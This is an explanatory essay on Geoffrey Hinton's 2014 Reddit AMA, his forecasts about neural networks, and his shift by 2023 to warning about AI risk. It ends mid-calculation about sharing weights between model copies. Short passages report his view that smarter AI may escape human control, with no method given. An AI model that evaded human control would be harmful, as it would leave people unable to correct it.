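# Geoffrey Hinton's 2014 Reddit AMA and his later change of mind about AI risk

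## What Hinton said on Reddit in November 2014, and how his forecasts turned out

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks. In November 2014 he held an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) on Reddit's machine learning forum, answering written questions from the public. In May 2023 he left Google and warned that AI might come to threaten humanity. The AMA is one record of what he believed before then.

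At the time of the session, Hinton was a professor at the University of Toronto and worked part-time for Google, which had bought his company, DNNresearch, for $44 million in March 2013. He and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had set it up in 2012, mainly so that a larger firm could hire all three by buying it. Hinton later told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that they auctioned the company in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe and stopped early because they had decided they would rather work at Google. "Part-time" may understate his role there. Yann LeCun, another pioneer in the field, said in his own AMA in May 2014 that Hinton was by then spending more time at Google than in Toronto, according to the excerpts in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*.

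A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and what the network has learned is stored in the weights. The standard way to set them is backpropagation. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. Repeating this step over small random samples of data is called "stochastic gradient descent".

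In a 1986 paper, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed what backpropagation was good for, though Hinton did not invent it. As an example, he told Mitchell about a tiny network that learned from 104 training examples to complete facts about family trees, naming the relative when given a person and a relationship. The trained network had six numbers for each person, which encoded features such as generation, nationality and branch of the family that nobody had programmed in.

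For most of the next 25 years the method impressed few people because it worked only on small problems. That changed in 2012 at the annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. The best earlier systems had stalled at an error rate of about 25%. The network that Krizhevsky built with Sutskever and Hinton, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15 or 16%. Two of Hinton's most vigorous opponents in computer vision, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, told him he had been right, which he said "never happens in science". When he answered questions on Reddit, he had only recently stopped being an outsider.

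The main accounts of the session outside Reddit are two reviews published in December 2014 by the data science site KDnuggets, *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* and *Geoff Hinton AMA*, the second by the doctoral student Zachary Lipton. Both cover only part of the session. The first sorts quotations by topic and mostly leaves out the questions, so it is unclear what Hinton was replying to in several of his best-known remarks. Lipton chose material that reflected his interest in whether neural networks have anything to do with brains.

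### The brain as a model

In his profile at the top of the thread, Hinton said his aim was to find an efficient learning procedure and show "that this is how the brain learns to see". He was more guarded in his answers. He thought the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, lent a lot of credibility to the idea that people learn layered representations by stochastic gradient descent. But he also thought researchers were probably a long way from understanding how the brain does it, and he saw only "a small chance" that the cortex really uses backpropagation. He had good reason to be cautious, because backpropagation needs error signals to travel backwards through the layers with the right strengths, and neuroscientists knew of no obvious mechanism for that.

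One user asked about Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher who had just told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that science has "precious little idea" how the brain learns. Hinton agreed with Jordan about the recent hype around deep learning. He disagreed on other points, KDnuggets reports, and insisted that much of the motivation for deep networks had come from looking at the brain. He answered the complaint that artificial units do not fire in spikes, as neurons do, by pointing to newer models that imitate spiking.

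His view of backpropagation changed. In 2017 he told Axios, in a report that Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* quotes, that he was "deeply suspicious" of it and wanted a new path. By early 2021 the interviewer in *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research* credited him with reviving the idea that the brain uses something like it, with differences in a neuron's activity serving as the error signal. He later came to suspect that digital systems may learn better than brains do. The scientific question remains open, so the "small chance" of 2014 can't yet be judged against an outcome.

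Hinton's engineering advice, that artificial networks should borrow from the brain, is easier to judge. He noted, for example, that the brain recognises objects and understands sentences with "surprisingly little serial depth", meaning few steps one after another, and said artificial networks should do the same. But by the end of 2015 the best image networks had more than a hundred layers. The title of Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) roughly reflects the general attitude a decade later, and the neuroscientist David Sussillo describes the "divergent paths" of neuroscience and AI in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026). The brain did inspire neural networks, but it was a poor guide to what would work next after 2014, as Hinton's own research shows most clearly.

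### Pooling and capsules

AlexNet was a convolutional network. Such a network slides small feature detectors over the whole image, so a corner detector works wherever the corner is. Pooling then divides the resulting map of features into small regions and keeps a single number from each, often the largest ("max-pooling"). This reduces the computation and usually makes the network less sensitive to slight shifts of the picture. It also discards each feature's precise location within its region and keeps only a coarse one, as *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

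In the AMA Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and said that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster". Lipton took him to be lamenting the lost spatial information, which seems right, since a network that detects an eye and a mouth but not exactly how they line up has a weak basis for recognizing a face. Hinton was partly criticizing his own work. AlexNet used max-pooling, and *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), a paper from his own group, had reported that pooling improves performance on images outside the training set.

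His remedy was capsules, which he said on Reddit were the main thing he had been working on. He wanted to replace the unstructured layers of ordinary networks with small groups of units, more like the columns of neurons in the cortex. Three years later, *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) described a full working version.

An ordinary unit outputs one number. A capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that a certain object or part is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt. To keep the length below 1, the program takes the capsule's total input $s$ and computes

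$$v = \frac{\|s\|^2}{1+\|s\|^2}\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}$$

which shrinks short arrows almost to nothing and leaves long ones just under 1. Each capsule then predicts the output of every capsule in the layer above, by multiplying its own vector by a learned matrix. A capsule that has detected a nose in effect predicts where the face is and which way it is turned, and a mouth capsule makes its own prediction. At first each capsule divides its output evenly among the possible wholes. The program compares each prediction with what the higher capsule actually outputs, shifts more of the signal towards the wholes where the two agree, and repeats, three times in most of the experiments. This procedure, "routing by agreement", was to do pooling's job of passing information upwards without throwing position away.

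The capsule network worked very well on handwritten digits. Its error rate on the standard test was 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many weights. On pairs of digits printed almost on top of each other, its error rate was 5.2%, against the convolutional network's 8.1%. Sabour and colleagues also trained it only on undistorted digits and tested it on slightly distorted ones. It got 79% right, while a comparable convolutional network got 66%. Capsule networks did less well on small colour photographs. A combination of seven had an error rate of 10.6%, roughly what convolutional networks had managed when researchers first tried them on the same pictures. Sabour and colleagues thought this was because capsules try to account for everything in an image, and photographs have messy backgrounds.

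Hinton still had high hopes. That November, he told the New York Times that he thought "history is going to repeat itself," as quoted in the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017).

Capsule networks did not match other designs on ImageNet, the test that had made Hinton's name with the wider public. The best capsule system reached about 60% accuracy, while the best transformers and convolutional networks, helped by much larger training sets, reached 90% or slightly more. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) give these figures in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, then try to explain the gap using 121 versions of the capsule design. If capsules really assemble parts into wholes, a given capsule should send its output to different places for different images. In a typical model with 16 capsules in each of its first four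 layers, those in the second and third layers had, on average, fewer than two effective destinations each. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 were still active. The error signal faded as it passed back through the layers, so many capsules never learned anything.

A smaller prediction also failed. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown in 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and Hinton said on Reddit that capsules might be harder to fool. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite two later papers in which capsule networks were as easy to fool as convolutional ones.

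Hinton conceded most of this himself. In the early 2021 interview, as KDnuggets printed it, he said that he and his collaborators had thought capsules would be easy to get working, and that they had since changed the training method. A month later, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) wrote that capsules had "not scaled well to larger datasets" and lacked the signature of really practical ideas, "which just want to work". He blamed the design, which sets aside a separate capsule for each type of part and so forces a decision about whether a car headlight and an eye are the same type. A capsule shared by both cannot tell a car from a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network misses what they have in common. The paper proposed a successor called GLOM, which he described as imaginary. A few researchers still work on the problem. One difficulty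 with the older approach, according to *Modern GLOM* (2026), is that the higher layers tend to give different wholes the same representation.

Hinton was right that something better than pooling would come along, though it owed little to capsules or to the cortex. Many of the strongest image systems are now vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, let every patch draw on information from every other, and do without max-pooling. The largest model in *ViT-5* (2026) classifies 86.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly after training on that collection alone. The best comparable convolutional network gets 85.5%, so the older design is still competitive.

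### Reasoning

In the AMA, Hinton praised a paper that three researchers at Google DeepMind had posted a few weeks earlier. He found it "very impressive" that their system could get a recurrent network to invent a sorting algorithm, and said it was the first time he had believed that deep learning would do "real reasoning in the not too distant future".

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from step to step. The usual version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that let it hold on to information for longer. What Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, added was a separate memory, a table of numbers that the network could write to and read from, much as a processor uses a computer's memory. (Alex Graves had earlier worked in Hinton's group.)

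An ordinary computer reads one memory location or another, with nothing in between, and backpropagation cannot work through such an all-or-nothing choice. Graves and his co-authors therefore made every read a blend. The network produces a weighting $w(i)$ over all the locations, positive numbers that add up to 1, and receives the weighted sum of their contents. It can set the weighting by content, by producing a search key $k$ and favouring the rows $M(i)$ that resemble it,

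$$w(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,K[k, M(i)]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta\,K[k, M(j)]\right)}$$

where $K$ measures similarity and $\beta$ how sharply to focus. It can also shift the weighting along to neighbouring rows. Every step is smooth, so ordinary training can tune the whole machine.

The tasks were small. In the simplest, the network learned to copy sequences of up to 20 random patterns, and it then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120, it duplicated one pattern and shifted everything after it out of place. An LSTM without the extra memory broke down on sequences only slightly longer than 20. In the sorting task, the network received 20 patterns, each with a priority, and had to return the top 16 in order. Graves and colleagues found that it wrote each pattern to a memory location that depended almost linearly on the pattern's priority, then read the locations in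 sequence. "Invent a sorting algorithm" is a fair but generous description, since the method was for a list of fixed length. In a related task, the network failed to keep count when it had to repeat a sequence more times than in training.

Hinton had little evidence for so large a conclusion, but it was correct. Starting in late 2024, the leading AI companies released language models that work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and by 2026 the best of these could solve research-level problems in mathematics. Readers may disagree about whether ten years counts as "not too distant". The route was different from the one he admired. Current systems are large language models, networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further on problems with checkable answers, and few of them have a separate memory of the 2014 kind. But nearly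 the same operation as the 2014 formula for searching memory by content, now called attention, is central to the transformer, the design behind most of these models. Researchers in Montreal independently developed a version of it in autumn 2014 while working on translation.

### Language and video

Hinton's most detailed surviving answer is about translation. A user reminded him of an earlier remark that computers were "still a very long way" from understanding what a sentence means. He replied that LSTMs now offered a lot more hope than when he had said that, and described new work by Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. One network, the encoder, reads an English sentence word by word, and its final state represents what Hinton called the "thought" behind the sentence. A second network, the decoder, starts from that state and gives a probability for every possible first French word. The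 program picks one, feeds it back in to get probabilities for the second word, and continues until it picks a full stop. Training uses backpropagation to raise the probability of good translations.

He was "pretty confident" that such pairs would take over within a few years. They did, and Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Some details turned out differently, since he expected a separate encoder and decoder for each language and a single network now usually handles many. Even so, this is the most exact and most successful of his recorded forecasts. Today's chatbots also write by picking a word and feeding it back in. He told Mitchell that in 2012 neither he nor the big companies had really realised that neural networks would work for language, even though his family-tree network of 1986 had been a miniature language model.

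Hinton's other near-term forecast, the one people quote, was that the most exciting areas of the next five years would be "really understanding videos and text". He said he would be disappointed if by then nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened", which expresses a hope and is somewhat weaker than a prediction. The five years ended in late 2019. Research systems of that time could attach a sentence to a short clip, or to each of several events in a longer one, but the results did not amount to a story. General-purpose models that can give a connected account of a long video arrived around 2024, about five years later than he had hoped, and are ordinary products in 2026.

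In a related answer, Hinton proposed that answering questions about pictures would be a better form of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. He said programs that shuffle words without understanding them, like the 1960s chatbot Eliza, often fool people because "we project meaning into their answers". Current models routinely answer questions about pictures, but few people think this settles whether the models understand.

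### The long-term future

KDnuggets quotes one sentence from Hinton on the distant future of machine learning. He thought it would probably turn out to be an idea that most of his colleagues then found "utterly ridiculous" and would reject if somebody submitted it to NIPS, the field's main conference, now called NeurIPS. The mention of a rejected paper suggests that he meant an unfashionable technical idea, like those he had pursued for decades, rather than a premonition of his 2023 concerns. The forecast can't be tested because it doesn't name the idea, but if anything, what followed was less strange than he expected. When a user asked him whether big new ideas or more computing power mattered more, he declined to choose. Looking back with Mitchell, he said that he and his colleagues had already solved the problem in the 1980s without knowing it, and that the main thing missing was data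 and computing power, with inventions like the transformer to make it efficient.

Neither review gets closer than that sentence to the questions that later occupied him. Neither quotes any answer about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control), about when machines might match people in general ability, or about what AI would do to jobs and politics. He may have given some, since both reviews also leave out his long answer on translation, which was among the most substantial things he wrote that day. Both reviewers were writing for data scientists, who in 2014 had more use for his opinion of pooling than for his views on danger. A year later, in a conversation at the Royal Society in London, he did talk about where the research might lead.

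## What he expected of human-level AI and its social effects, 2015 to 2022

The dated evidence nearest to the AMA doesn't fit the many accounts in which Hinton was unworried about AI until 2023. In May 2015, six months after the Reddit session, he gave the keynote talk at a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society. Another speaker was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that AI much more capable than people might slip out of human control and cause human extinction. Afterwards Hinton and Bostrom talked in a crowd of researchers. Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) reported the exchange in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for The New Yorker.

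Hinton said human-level AI would come "no sooner than 2070", so he thought it was at least 55 years away. He was more sceptical than most of his colleagues. In an informal survey by Bostrom, the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

"I am in the camp that is hopeless," Hinton went on. Bostrom had complained earlier in the day that some people thought it hopeless to try to control advanced AI and others thought the problem would solve itself, so neither camp saw any reason to make an effort now. Hinton seems to have placed himself in the first camp. But when Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton answered with a prediction about people: "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." He believed that agencies like the US National Security Agency (NSA) were already trying to abuse similar technology. This prediction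 doesn't depend on machines having goals of their own, or on anything happening in 2070.

Bostrom asked Hinton why, in that case, he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the atomic bomb "technically sweet". Hinton's answer amounts to an admission that he expected serious harm from his field and carried on because he enjoyed finding things out, though it is not a forecast.

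Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control such an AI. Hinton said that was like asking if a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but otherwise there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He looked as if he might say more, but a scientist called everyone to drinks. Hinton was arguing from precedent, which doesn't rule out that somebody might find a way.

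These few sentences come from one reporter's account of the end of a conference, and Hinton may have been partly playing to his audience. Still, he was plainly pessimistic about both misuse and control. He also thought it would be at least half a century before the machines he doubted anyone could control would exist.

### Control

That distance seems to have mattered more to him than the argument did. In the same week as the Royal Society meeting, The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported that he played down Elon Musk's fear that something seriously dangerous might happen within five or ten years. "I'm more scared about the things that have already happened," Hinton said. BBVA's *Geoff Hinton* (2017) summarises an interview for a Spanish science prize in which he said it would be "a long time" before anyone needed to worry about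 more intelligent machines taking over.

He was more specific in an interview with Martin Ford (2018) in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of conversations with AI researchers. He named two existential threats he considered "much bigger than AI": nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab making a virus that was very contagious and lethal but slow to show symptoms. People should worry about those, he said, "not ultra-intelligent systems". He was ranking the dangers, and had not taken back what he said in 2015 about children and parents.

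Hinton later told Ben Lazarus of The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", which seems a fair description. He had a reason to expect control to fail but, as far as his public statements show, did not act on it for eight years. This was somewhat inconsistent, since a problem that looks hopeless in 2070 would be a good one to start on early. Bostrom made that complaint about both camps. But Hinton's position was common among AI researchers at the time, most of whom thought the question too remote to be useful.

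### Misuse by governments and others

Hinton had feared misuse for longer and more consistently. Lazarus reports that he left a job in the United States because of government funding for AI. In 2015 his main example was surveillance. He told The Guardian that improving the technology would help the NSA misuse it, and that this worried him more than "autonomous killer robots" did.

By early 2017 he saw armed robots as a more pressing concern. He told his BBVA interviewer that AI was already good enough for building autonomous weapons, that it would be awful to have "someone like Hitler" in charge of large fleets of small armed drones, and that the world needed something like new Geneva Conventions. That November he and four others wrote an open letter to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio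 and colleagues, 2017) asked Canada to become the 20th country to support a ban on weapons that choose and kill their targets without meaningful human control. It asked Trudeau to back the ban at a United Nations meeting in Geneva later that month and then work towards a treaty, as Canada had done with landmines in the 1990s. More than 650 people signed. The letter warned of wars fought too fast for humans to follow, with machines deciding who lives and dies, but did not discuss machines turning on their owners.

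When Ford asked about a moratorium on research into weapons that kill without a person in the loop, Hinton said nobody would get one, just as nobody had stopped the development of nerve agents. But international agreements had kept nerve agents from being widely used, and he wanted the same for these weapons. He also worried about the manipulation of voters, citing Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had misused Facebook data. Asked whether there was a place for regulation, he said "lots", and added that he was no expert.

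### Jobs, and the radiologists

On employment, he told Ford that higher productivity ought to be good, but that whether it turned out well "depends entirely on the social system". A society might share the gains fairly, or give them all to the richest 1% and "treat the rest of the people like dirt". He thought a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was "a very sensible idea", and said he had moved to Canada partly for its higher taxes. In VentureBeat's *AGI is nowhere close to being a reality*, from December 2018, he said AI would take over more and more routine tasks but was "not going to replace you".

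At a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". The podcast site Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though "it might be ten". According to *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a website about MRI, he compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers the "extraordinary confidence" of the statement. Two other leading researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected.

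Gans points out that Hinton gave advice as well as making a prediction, and the advice was bad. By May 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expected the number of radiologists to grow by another 26% over the next 30 years. This evidence is limited to one large hospital and one professional body's forecast, but neither suggests that the profession is dying out. Following the advice could also have done lasting harm, because training takes so long. A doctor who wrote about Hinton's prediction in The New Republic in October 2024 had been in college when he made it and was still in the second year of residency.

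Hinton admitted the error to the New York Times in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now thought AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

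Some of his statements from the time support this explanation. In the early 2017 interview for BBVA, he said only that computers would soon be better than radiologists "at reading CAT scans, MRI scans and x-rays", and that healthcare would improve as a result. In 2018, when he wrote about deep learning for a medical journal, he was still discussing how accurate a diagnosis would be. One objection was that a neural network cannot explain its decisions. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he replied by drawing a "2" and asking what made it a two. He said he could produce a two with none of the features people listed, and that a radiologist's explanations were no better. But the narrower claim would justify his advice to stop training radiologists only if reading images were nearly the whole job, and radiologists also carry out procedures, decide which scans a patient needs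 and discuss the results with other doctors.

He returned to the subject in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. According to a machine-written profile on the interview archive CEOInterviews.ai, he has lately blamed the mistake on not fully understanding what radiologists do and on the elastic demand for healthcare. With elastic demand, doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper and quicker to read, so each radiologist can do more work without hospitals needing fewer radiologists. This is a better explanation than the one from 2025 because it covers the jobs as well as the images. It also suggests some caution about his later, gloomier forecasts for other occupations, where demand may also rise as the work becomes cheaper.

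### The date of human-level AI

Of his four beliefs, the one about timing, "no sooner than 2070", was the least pessimistic, in the sense that it put any trouble far off. Even so, the date was not especially late compared with his earlier view. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (The New Yorker, 2023) reports that decades earlier he had seen his work as part of a project that might succeed a century later, after his death.

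In May 2015 Hinton told The Guardian that computers would have something like common sense, which the newspaper put at "within a decade". He based this on the sentence representations from the translation work he had described on Reddit, which he now called "thought vectors". A program can add and subtract such vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for France from the one for Paris and adding the one for Italy gives a result close to Rome. He thought this approach would let computers converse naturally and make leaps of logic, and that people might come to treat them as friends. He expected irony to be harder, and said computers would "reach the level of Americans before Brits". Ten years later hundreds of millions of people were chatting with AI systems, some of them for company, so this forecast held up much better than the one about radiologists. But in 2015 he evidently thought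 that a machine could have common sense and still be 45 years or more from matching a person.

He explained part of the reason to Ford in 2018. He did not expect single machines that got steadily better at everything, like the android in *Star Trek*. He expected neural networks, for example, to become much better than people at interpreting medical images while remaining much worse at reasoning about them. Ford pressed him on when a machine would be able to hold a wide-ranging, two-hour conversation as good as one with a human being. Hinton saw "a reasonable amount of probability" that this would happen in "somewhere between 10 and 100 years", and a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He added that there was a big probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the century.

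His estimate of "between 10 and 100 years" meant 2028 to 2118. That range has 2070 near its middle, so it doesn't show that his timeline had moved. But he had dropped his earlier lower limit of "no sooner than 2070", and his range now included the 2030s.

Hinton had, if anything, grown more cautious since the AMA about how soon machines would reason well. He told Ford that it would be "quite a long time" before large networks reasoned as well as people. He thought reasoning had evolved late in humans, building on perception and movement, and expected machines to acquire it late too. He repeated the point in a WIRED interview excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer* (2019), where he called abstract reasoning one of the last things people learn to do. As with capsules, he took the brain as a guide, but language models did not develop these abilities in the same order as humans.

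The best evidence from just before his change of mind is *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, a podcast recorded for GV, Google's venture capital arm, and released in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. The hosts asked whether AI researchers were on the cusp of true artificial intelligence. "I always believe we're gonna get there in about five years," he said. A host remarked that it is always five years away, and Hinton, who was 74, joked that this time he had only five years left. The exchange was too lighthearted to count as a forecast. When they asked him more seriously about the future, he said he was very wary of predicting beyond about five years. In his view, deep learning had hit no roadblocks and networks still worked better as they got bigger, but the field needed more ideas as important as the transformer. One candidate was "fast weights", connection strengths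 that change and fade quickly, acting as a short-term memory.

Since Hinton would not predict more than five years ahead, he could no longer be sure that human-level AI would not arrive before 2070, but he had not proposed an earlier date. In 2023 he said that until recently he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer.

In the same podcast Hinton described two kinds of computer. Ordinary digital computers are "immortal" because the same weights can run on another copy of the hardware if the first one fails. In a "mortal" computer, what the network learns suits only the hardware it learned on and is lost when that hardware fails. The most it can do is train a younger machine to imitate it. Hinton had told Ford in 2018 that people can't hand over the connection strengths in their brains either, and that very advanced AI would need whole communities of systems, which could learn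 from far more data than any one of them could see. In April 2022 he recommended mortal computers because they would be cheap. A two-dollar chip running on a few watts could let people talk to their toaster about their toast. A year later, a similar comparison between the two kinds of computer was central to his alarm about AI.

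## Why he changed his mind in 2023

The first clear public sign of the change was a television interview. Brook Silva-Braga of CBS recorded it in Toronto on 1 March 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), while Hinton still worked for Google. A forum post, *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, transcribes the main passage. Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might be "20 years or less". Asked whether five years was a silly guess, Hinton said he wouldn't completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way". His tone was milder than it would be in May. He called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and most of what he said about danger concerned Vladimir Putin and political systems that need "everybody to be sensible".

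### Leaving Google

Hinton left Google at the end of April, and the New York Times broke the news on 1 May. He thought the article implied that he had left to criticise the company. In a tweet the same day, he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly" (Neowin, *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023).

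Hinton also left Google partly because of his age. He was 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire, TechPowerUp reports. Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, at a technology conference two days after the Times article, Hinton gave his age as one reason and his change of mind about digital intelligence as another. In a June 2024 oral history interview with the University of Edinburgh, he said he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people.

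*The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) goes a little too far in saying that Hinton resigned specifically to share his concerns. He might well have retired at about that time anyway. His resignation is weaker evidence of alarm than the headlines suggested, and what he said afterwards is better evidence.

He had little to say against Google. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he told the Times Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and forced Google to compete. At the conference he said Google had done nothing wrong, and he blamed competition between companies and between countries. He also told the Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.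 But by November, The New Yorker reported that he had no regrets and had sent a journalist a link to Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien".

Over the following months he made his case in lectures at Cambridge, Toronto, MIT and finally Oxford, where he gave the *Romanes Lecture* (2024). According to the University of Toronto, he attributed his alarm to the rapid progress of language models and the advantages that digital systems get from being easy to copy.

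### Jokes

For years Hinton had told people that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny, which he used as a kind of litmus test. Some months before he left Google, he made up a joke, which he no longer remembers, and asked PaLM, the company's large language model, to explain it. The explanation was clear and correct, and it astonished him.

Hinton does remember one joke that he tried on ChatGPT. When Fox News asked him for an interview, he replied, "Fox News is an oxy moron." ChatGPT first explained that he was calling Fox fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. To explain the joke this way, a program has to connect the misplaced space, the drug and Hinton's opinion of Fox News. A newly invented joke is also unlikely to be in the training data, although similar puns may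 be. One or two jokes are weak evidence of general ability, but Hinton had chosen the test himself and had expected machines to fail it for a long time, so he had good reason to doubt his other forecasts too.

He also said GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, was one reason he changed his mind. But OpenAI released it two weeks after he recorded the CBS interview, so unless he saw it early, it can only have strengthened a view he already held. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, which draws on the Times, dates the start of the shift to 2022. Until then, he had thought these systems were a powerful way to generate language but inferior to people.

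The idea that networks understand what they read was not new to Hinton. The journalist Robert Wright, who had interviewed him four decades earlier, makes this point in Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power*. He cites a talk from about 2018 in which Hinton described translation much as he had on Reddit in 2014, with a "thought" behind each sentence. Wright suggests that Hinton did not appreciate what this implied until he saw a powerful network trained on vast amounts of text. This seems right. Hinton was surprised by how well the same idea worked with more data and larger networks.

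### Digital and mortal computers

PaLM was also far simpler than a brain. Hinton had assumed in 2014 that artificial networks would improve by becoming more like brains, and in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he "had always believed" this would make them smarter. He lost this belief in his last years at Google, while looking for a way to run language models on brain-like hardware that would use much less power. The work made him see what would be lost by using such hardware. "It was because of the research I was doing at Google," he says of his change of mind, in a page of quotations titled *Geoffrey Hinton*.

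In a digital computer, a weight is a number in memory, and the processor spends energy fetching it and multiplying by it. An analog chip can do the same sum with physics. If each weight is the conductance $G_i$ of a tiny component and each input is a voltage $V_i$, the current that flows out is

$$I = \sum_i G_i V_i$$

which is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs. No two such chips are exactly alike. Training finds conductances that suit the quirks of one chip, and the same values on another chip would compute something else.

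This causes trouble for backpropagation, which needs an exact description of the network's calculation, because nobody has one for a chip full of unknown quirks. In December 2022 Hinton proposed a substitute in a paper called *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*. The network processes a real example, such as an image with the right label, and then a false one, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its total activity, the sum of the squares of its units' outputs, is high for the real example and low for the false one. No error signal travels backwards, so training a layer doesn't require a description of how the others work.

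The paper also discussed "mortal computation", the low-power but uncopyable kind of computing he had described in April 2022. He was enthusiastic about it, telling The New Yorker that a system might go "from using a megawatt to thirty watts". In a talk reported in *We will see a completely new type of computer*, he said people might grow such machines instead of making them in expensive factories.

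The drawback of mortal computers is that they can't be copied. "They would have to go to school," Hinton said. Digital hardware allows exact copies but uses a lot of energy and must be manufactured precisely, as Hinton explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). He gave a second drawback of mortal computers in the abstract of his Cambridge lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023), where he wrote that backpropagation "scales much better" than any method yet found for analog hardware.

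He concluded there that large-scale digital computation was "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. Yet his 2018 interview with Ford shows that he had known for years that brains can't share what they learn in this way. In December 2022 he still presented losing the ability to copy as a reasonable exchange for cheap computing. By May he thought that copying might be worth more than the energy it required. The new evidence was how well the models performed, and the comparison with mortal computers gave him an explanation for it.

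### Sharing weights

The explanation depends on how copies of a model learn together. They all start with the same weights $w$. Each of the $n$ copies reads different data and works out the change $\Delta w_i$ that would help it absorb what it has read. The copies then exchange these changes, and all of them apply the average:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta w_i$$

Each copy now gets some benefit from data it never saw. Hinton's example in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* has 10,000 copies. The method works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. People have to share what they know by talking, because their brains are wired differently and a list of all the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless to another.

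Hinton puts numbers on the difference. A sentence carries about 100 bits of information, according to a listener's notes on one of his lectures, published under the title *Hinton*. Copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they share, he says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. So

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{2}\ \text{bits per sentence}} = 10^{10}$$

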